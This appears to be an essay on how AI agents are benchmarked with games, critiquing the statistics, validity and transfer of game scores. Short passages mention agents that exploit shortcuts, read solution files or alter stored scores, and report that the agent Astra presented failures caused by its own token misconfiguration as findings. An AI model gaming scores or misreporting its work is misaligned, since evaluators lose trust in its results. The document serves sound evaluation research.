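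### AI GameStore: 100 games, two minutes each

The most direct attempt to produce new games with little effort is a suite of 100 small games adapted from popular ones, which Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) present in *AI GAMESTORE*. They propose testing models on samples of all the games that people could design and enjoy. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, by contrast, covers every computable environment, most of which nobody would want to play as games.

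Ying and colleagues began with the top charts of Apple's App Store in 15 countries and a list of independent games on the online shop Steam. They kept popular, highly rated games that a person could play within a few minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each, a program tested it for bugs, and a person played it and asked for corrections. The process took about half an hour per game. When 25 people compared ten of the adaptations with clips of the originals, they rated the similarity of the rules and mechanics at 86 out of 100, against 17 for clips of unrelated games.

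The researchers saved money on the episodes as well. Each lasts two minutes of game time, and the game pauses once a second for the model to choose its actions for the next second. The harness sends recent screenshots and a page of the model's own notes instead of the whole history. Testing one model takes

100 games × 3 episodes × 120 steps × 1 call per step = 36,000 calls

SmartPlay's six games could be run for more than six times as many episodes. GPT-5.2 typically used about 108,000 tokens per game, so 300 episodes would use about 32 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Astra used in its single Portal run.

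Seven models from 2025 and 106 people played the games, with each person playing ten. The researchers scaled the scores for each game so that the human median was 100. They then raised any model score below 1 to 1, capped scores at 10,000, and took each model's geometric mean over all games. GPT-5.2 had the highest mean, 8.3, but the top six models were too close to rank.

Ying and colleagues describe the best models as scoring less than 10% of the human average on most of the games. But their more detailed results show that models got almost nowhere on 30% to 40% of the games and reached about 10% to 30% of the human level on most of the others. A geometric mean gives great weight to very low scores. If a model scored 1 on 35 games and 25 on the other 65, its geometric mean would be about 8, while its ordinary average would be 16.6. The geometric mean also depends on the minimum score. If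 the researchers had raised the lowest scores only to 0.1 instead of 1, the geometric mean in this example would fall from 8 to less than 4.

Using more games made the results more precise. On the ten published games, GPT-5.2's score had a 95% range of 2.7 to 16.2, with the top six times the bottom. On all 100 games, the range was 5.9 to 11.3, with the top less than twice the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, which suits a geometric mean, the first range is 2.8 times as wide as the second. The variance formula predicts a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on the ten games but came third on the full set.

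But the 100 games cover a limited range. None lasts longer than two minutes, none depends mainly on memory, and only four depend mainly on planning. More games of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how well models play short casual games but would not show how well they play long ones. Because each game takes only half an hour to build, the researchers could fill some of the gaps with little work, but longer episodes would take more computation every time a model played them.

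### DiG-bench: 70 games, mostly played once

DiG-bench goes further in favoring many games over many episodes, since most models played each of its 70 text games only once. The games' hidden rules vary widely. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, characters called knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into seven tiers by how hard they were for models.

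Claude Opus 5, the strongest model Battleday and colleagues tested on all 70 games, won 50, while Qwen 3.6 27B won one. The researchers do not report how much these results might vary, but single runs are enough to estimate it. With one episode per game, the spread of wins and losses reflects both the choice of games and luck in play. For Opus 5, the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 70) = 0.054, so its 71% win rate has a margin of about ±11 points. Its lead over Qwen is far too large to be chance. Larger effects need fewer episodes, so single runs were also enough to show how much knowing the rules helped Gemini 3.1 Pro.

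The results for each tier are much less certain. Clark notes in *Import AI 469*, a newsletter about AI research, that only Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 won any games in the hardest tier, with a success rate of 20%. That is presumably two wins in ten games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. If Battleday and colleagues used the same runs to sort the games, the tiers also look more distinct than they are, because a game that several models lost through bad luck would be placed in a harder tier.

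Single runs are even weaker evidence about an individual game. Together, the models in the plain harness won 57 of the 70 games, but this does not mean that each of those 57 has a model that can win it reliably. If eight models each had a 10% chance of winning a game, there would be a 57% chance that at least one would win it.

The comparison with people has the same problem. Battleday and colleagues report only that at least one person beat each game at the first attempt, so any one person might have won far fewer than 70 games. Clark, however, contrasts the models' 20% with the 100% that "individual humans" achieved, and expects models to match people by the middle of 2027. A fair test of that forecast would need the success rate of typical players, including those who gave up.

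The budget limit was also $100 per game for GPT-5.5 but $200 for Opus 5, while several open models had a 12-hour limit instead. GPT-5.5 had room for only about a quarter as much history. These differences may explain part of the gap between the models.

Short text observations keep the price per call low, but they also change the task. Battleday and colleagues translated five public ARC-AGI-3 games into their text format, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The same model had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. Those were different games with stricter scoring, but the contrast suggests that a cheaper text format can remove much of a game's difficulty.

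### What cheaper episodes leave out

Other ways to economize are to shorten each episode or get more information from it. The PokéAgent Challenge and EBR-bench, for example, use only the opening of a long game. Short segments make repeated runs practical, but they leave out the later effects of early mistakes. They can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that gets through each segment 90% of the time would finish only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of full games made up of ten such segments.

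Step limits cap the cost of a test, but an agent that would have succeeded with more steps fails. This matters more in TALES, where even an expert runs out of steps in the Jericho games, than in TextQuests, where extra steps hardly helped GPT-5. A few longer trial runs can show whether a limit is cutting off agents that are still improving.

Scoring an agent's progress gives more information per episode than recording only wins and losses. At a win rate of 50%, win-loss results have a standard deviation of 0.5. If progress scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, one episode scored for progress gives as precise an average as about six scored only for wins and losses, since (0.5 / 0.2)² is 6.25. But an agent can make progress without winning, and in GameWorld the best agent came much closer to a human beginner on progress than on wins.

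Fewer repeats save money. Epoch AI cut the number of runs in its larger EBR-bench experiments from ten to five to make room for other experiments, which makes the standard error about 41% larger. A test can do without repeats if one success is enough to answer its question. In Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 models wrote programs for the tiny processors in a puzzle game. Each had one scored attempt at each of 55 puzzles, with a time limit of 10 to 45 minutes. On 18 of the puzzles, the models found solutions that improved on the players' best known trade-offs between speed and size, and three of these set speed records. Anyone can run a winning program to check it, so a record stands even if the model would fail on later attempts. A ranking of the 16 models would still have the usual uncertainty of single runs.

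### Testing one move at a time

A single position from a game is the substitute that takes the least compute to run. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions, each with one best move for the model to find. A program produced them by having Stockfish play games at varying strengths, then selecting positions where Stockfish had missed the only good move, leaving out obvious captures. None of the positions appears anywhere else, and the program can generate harder ones as models improve.

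Epoch AI describes the test as a "lite" version of longer game tests that still seems to measure planning and spatial reasoning. It usually takes one call per position, or about 100 calls in total. A call can still be expensive, because each model may write up to a million tokens per puzzle, which would cost $50 at Astra's output price.

A hundred positions are enough to detect large improvements. In December 2025, the best leading model scored below 40%. By July 2026, The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.6 Sol first, with 64%, a gain too large to be due to chance. Epoch has since released a second version of the test, whose scores are similar but not exactly comparable.

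The comparison with people is less precise. Five players each tried 20 of the positions, and the best two each solved 75%. With so few positions, their true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, a range that includes GPT-5.6 Sol's 64%. The positions given to people were also harder than average, since models scored about five points lower on them than on the full set.

A puzzle tests one decision in a position that another player reached. The model doesn't have to carry out a plan over many moves, recover from its own mistakes or remember what it was trying to do. Puzzle selection also favours positions with one clearly best move, while a real game often requires choosing between several reasonable ones. Having the model play the next ten moves against Stockfish from the same positions would test some of these abilities. It would take about ten times as many calls,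 but still far fewer than 100 full games.

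## What a game result says about other abilities

A game score has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. A game is a valid test of planning, for example, if agents that plan better score higher and other differences between them, such as how well they read the screen, hardly affect the score. Testing agents on more games and episodes makes a score more precise, but it cannot show which ability the score measures.

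### Four claims

People often run four claims together when they discuss a game result. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of Slay the Spire at base difficulty. Someone might conclude that it can win Slay the Spire, that it would win similar games, that it is good at planning, or that it would do well at useful work. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent can win this game | a verified win, and many episodes to show how often it wins |
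| It would win similar games | results on related games that are new to it |
| It has a named ability, such as planning | scores that change when only the need for planning changes, and that match other tests of planning better than they match tests of anything else |
| It will do well at useful work | results on the work itself, or a record of game scores predicting such results |

It is hard to infer a named ability, such as planning, from a game score because many other things affect the score. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Craftax, an expanded version of Crafter, in three formats. The model earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw a grid of characters, 3.7% when it saw a picture, and 0.3% when it saw a list of the 99 nearby squares with their coordinates. Craftax requires the same planning in each format, but a reader who saw only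 the last score might conclude that the model cannot plan. Weighting several games by how much planning they seem to need, as SmartPlay does, doesn't solve this problem.

### Points without the ability

An agent can also score well without the ability the designers meant to test. In some Atari games, it can collect the same small reward over and over. In EBR-bench, one card let Astra bypass much of the strategy until Epoch AI banned the card. An agent that can run code may be able to go outside the game's rules, for example by reading a file that contains the solution or changing the stored score.

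An agent that uses a legal shortcut has still won the game, but its win is weak evidence of planning if a poor planner could have used the same shortcut. The shortcut also may not exist in similar games, so the agent may not do as well in them. If an agent changes the stored score, its result doesn't even show that it can win the game it was tested on.

A test can also become less valid as models improve. Researchers who checked EBR-bench on the models before Astra would have found that scores reflected play across the whole game, but this was not true of Astra's score. It helps to read the transcripts behind new high scores and to rerun the agent after blocking any shortcut it used.

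### Correlations with other benchmarks

If a game tests planning, models that do well in it should also do well in other tests of planning. *lmgame-Bench* looked for such links by comparing eight models' game results with their scores on 20 established benchmarks. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order.

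Sokoban scores correlated strongly with scores on maths and coding benchmarks, and Candy Crush scores also correlated with coding. Tetris and 2048 scores correlated with scores on puzzle tests such as Connections, in which the player sorts words into groups. Ace Attorney scores correlated with those on a language test. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much.

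Eight models are very few for this purpose, because chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.74 or stronger, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations, so about five would be that strong even if no game were related to any benchmark.

The choice of models is also a problem. Five of the eight were reasoning models. The other three, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, all scored zero in Sokoban even with the harness's modules on. A benchmark that ranked the five reasoning models above the other three, but ordered each group at random, would still have an average correlation of about 0.74 with the Sokoban scores. The link between Sokoban and maths may therefore show only that long reasoning helps with both.

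Hu and colleagues also tried to predict each game's ranking from the models' results in language, physics, visual understanding, maths and coding. For Sokoban, the predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ranking. But this method fits six numbers, a weight for each field and a constant, to what are presumably the same eight models. An ordinary regression of that size would typically reach about 0.85 with random numbers in place of the benchmark results. (The published weights are never negative. If the method ruled out negative weights, a lucky fit would be somewhat less likely.)

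For 2048, the correlation was only 0.25. The researchers attribute the 2048 ranking mainly to maths and coding, although coding has a weight of zero in their formula for that game. A third analysis reduced all the results to four underlying abilities and linked Sokoban to puzzle-solving and physical reasoning instead of coding. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) also reports that Sokoban is associated with maths and coding, but its analysis is so similar that it adds little.

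### Models that improve together

Even a reliable correlation between game scores and other abilities would be hard to interpret, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children of different ages because older children tend to have bigger feet and read better.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests agree once general capability is taken out. For a game g, a planning test p and a measure of general capability c, it is

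(r_gp − r_gc × r_pc) / √((1 − r_gc²)(1 − r_pc²))

where r_gp is the ordinary correlation between g and p, and so on. Suppose that the game and the planning test each have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability. That alone would give them a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. If the observed correlation is 0.85, the partial correlation is 0.04 / 0.19, or about 0.21. With a dozen models, its 95% range would run from about −0.45 to 0.72. An impressive correlation of 0.85 would therefore be almost no evidence that the game measures planning in particular.

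For EBR-bench, Epoch AI makes a more useful comparison by plotting each model's score against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A line on the plot shows the score predicted from the index, and a model above it plays Earthborne Rangers better than its general capability would suggest. A model's distance from the line is better evidence of a specific ability than the upward trend is, although some of these distances will be due to chance.

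On EBR-bench in July 2026, newer models scored higher than older ones, but practice helped none of them. A correlation between those scores and the index would have reflected general progress, but readers could easily have mistaken it for evidence that the test measured learning. EBR-bench's learning score is a better check of learning because only the amount of practice changes.

### Training on games, testing on something else

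Researchers can also train a model on games and see what else improves. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had small language models play noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple negotiation game against copies of themselves. The models received a reward only at the end of each game, based on the result. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in maths.

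Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games and, separately, on 100 maths problems and 100 coding problems, using the same learning method each time. They compared the trained models on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning problems that computers generate and check. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a small version of Sokoban and, in another experiment, on a small version of Tetris. Their tests included Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping website.

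| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three games (Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base) | eight reasoning benchmarks | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| 100 games (Creus Castanyer and colleagues) | Reasoning Gym | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| | MathArena (competition maths) | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| | SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Sokoban (Hu and colleagues) | Blocksworld, two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 |
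| | Blocksworld, text | 64.7 | 64.1 |
| | WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| | GSM8K (school maths) | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| | BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Some of these gains are large, but it is less clear what the models learned. Training on Kuhn Poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games. Kuhn Poker has only three cards and is unlikely to teach much mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so any reward for good results may have taught it to work through a problem and commit to an answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had that training, gained only two points. But Liu and colleagues report that a model already trained to reason also benefited. They found passages in which models working on maths problems reused habits from the games, such as considering each case in turn or calculating an expected value.

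The Blocksworld results suggest a narrower kind of transfer. Training on Sokoban more than tripled the model's score on the two-dimensional version but did not improve its score on the text version. Better planning should have raised both scores, so the model may instead have become better at reading a grid, which Sokoban also requires.

The experiment with 100 games has the best controls. Training on games raised the Reasoning Gym score to 63.5%, compared with 62.3% for maths and 59.0% for coding. But the researchers trained each model only once, so another run could reverse the small lead over maths. Maths training scored higher when answers had to be shorter.

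Part of the gain probably comes from finishing answers within the length limit. Before training, the model hit the limit in 22.6% of its answers, and after training on games it did so in 6.5%. That 16-point drop is large enough to account for the whole 7.4-point rise in accuracy. Training on maths and coding also made the model less likely to hit the limit, so this doesn't explain why training on games worked slightly better. The researchers tested the trained model on new episodes of the same 100 games but not on other games, so the experiment provides no evidence about similar games.

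Rewarding a model for winning reinforces tricks that work in only one game along with reasoning that is useful elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) addresses this problem by giving extra weight to games in which the model reasoned more abstractly, and it reports substantial gains in maths, general reasoning and coding. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) likewise notes that win rates reveal little about whether reasoning will carry over to formal problems.

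These experiments show that practice at games can improve some other skills, at least in models with four to eight billion parameters, but they don't show that a high game score indicates those skills. Amber Eye, for example, plays Slay the Spire far better than any language model but cannot solve arithmetic problems. The published *lmgame-Bench* still claims in its abstract that games align with core abilities, but the abstract no longer mentions the training results.

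### The same models at work

The most direct evidence about useful work comes from testing models on real work tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, and Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

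Mantell and Stewart reported this result in the same newsletter as the models' success at Slay the Spire. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, which had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its maker's own memory system.

The contrast is real, but the test exaggerates it, partly because Epoch removes tasks that models can already do. For example, it dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test made up of the remaining tasks will always make models look less useful than they are.

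The standard is also all or nothing, so a model can do most of a job well and still almost never complete one. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test based on projects that last several weeks, with thousands of emails, messages and other files. Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of criteria but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. For example, an agent that met each of 20 criteria 84% of the time, independently, would meet all 20 in about 3% of tasks.

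Models are improving at work as well. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an agent's work on a freelance project as at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models meet this standard substantially more often than earlier ones. But Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tests like this one use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over a profession from end to end.

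### Clear goals and closed rules

A sceptic would say that the clear goals, quick feedback and closed rules of games suit these models, and that much useful work lacks them. Hong and colleagues found a similar difference among work tasks, with models doing better on clearly defined ones, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. For instance, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with far too much information despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

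One of Astra's errors shows why feedback matters. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent with a wrong theory soon makes a move that doesn't work and can then rethink. The pilot experiment gave Astra no such feedback, so it had to suspect the mistake on its own.

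Games vary more than this criticism suggests. ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules and the goal, EBR-bench makes the agent discover its objectives, and a mistake in NetHack may cause harm thousands of turns later. Games also test long sequences of decisions, which a list of separate questions cannot. They are easier to repeat than real work tasks, which take expert time to set up and judge. However, games rarely test whether a finished product is good enough for someone else to use.

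Games are more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting success at work. An agent that loses track of a clear goal in a game it can read easily will probably have at least as much trouble on a project with a vague goal. But winning the game doesn't mean an agent will succeed at the project, where it may fail for reasons that never came up in play.

Whether a game score adds anything to what general capability already predicts is a question that data could answer. For a group of models, researchers could fit

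work score = a + b × capability index + c × game score

If c were clearly above zero, the game would help distinguish between models with the same index score. Epoch is well placed to estimate c because it runs EBR-bench, SpireClimb, the index and the work tasks. But each round of its work test has covered only six models, too few for a reliable estimate.
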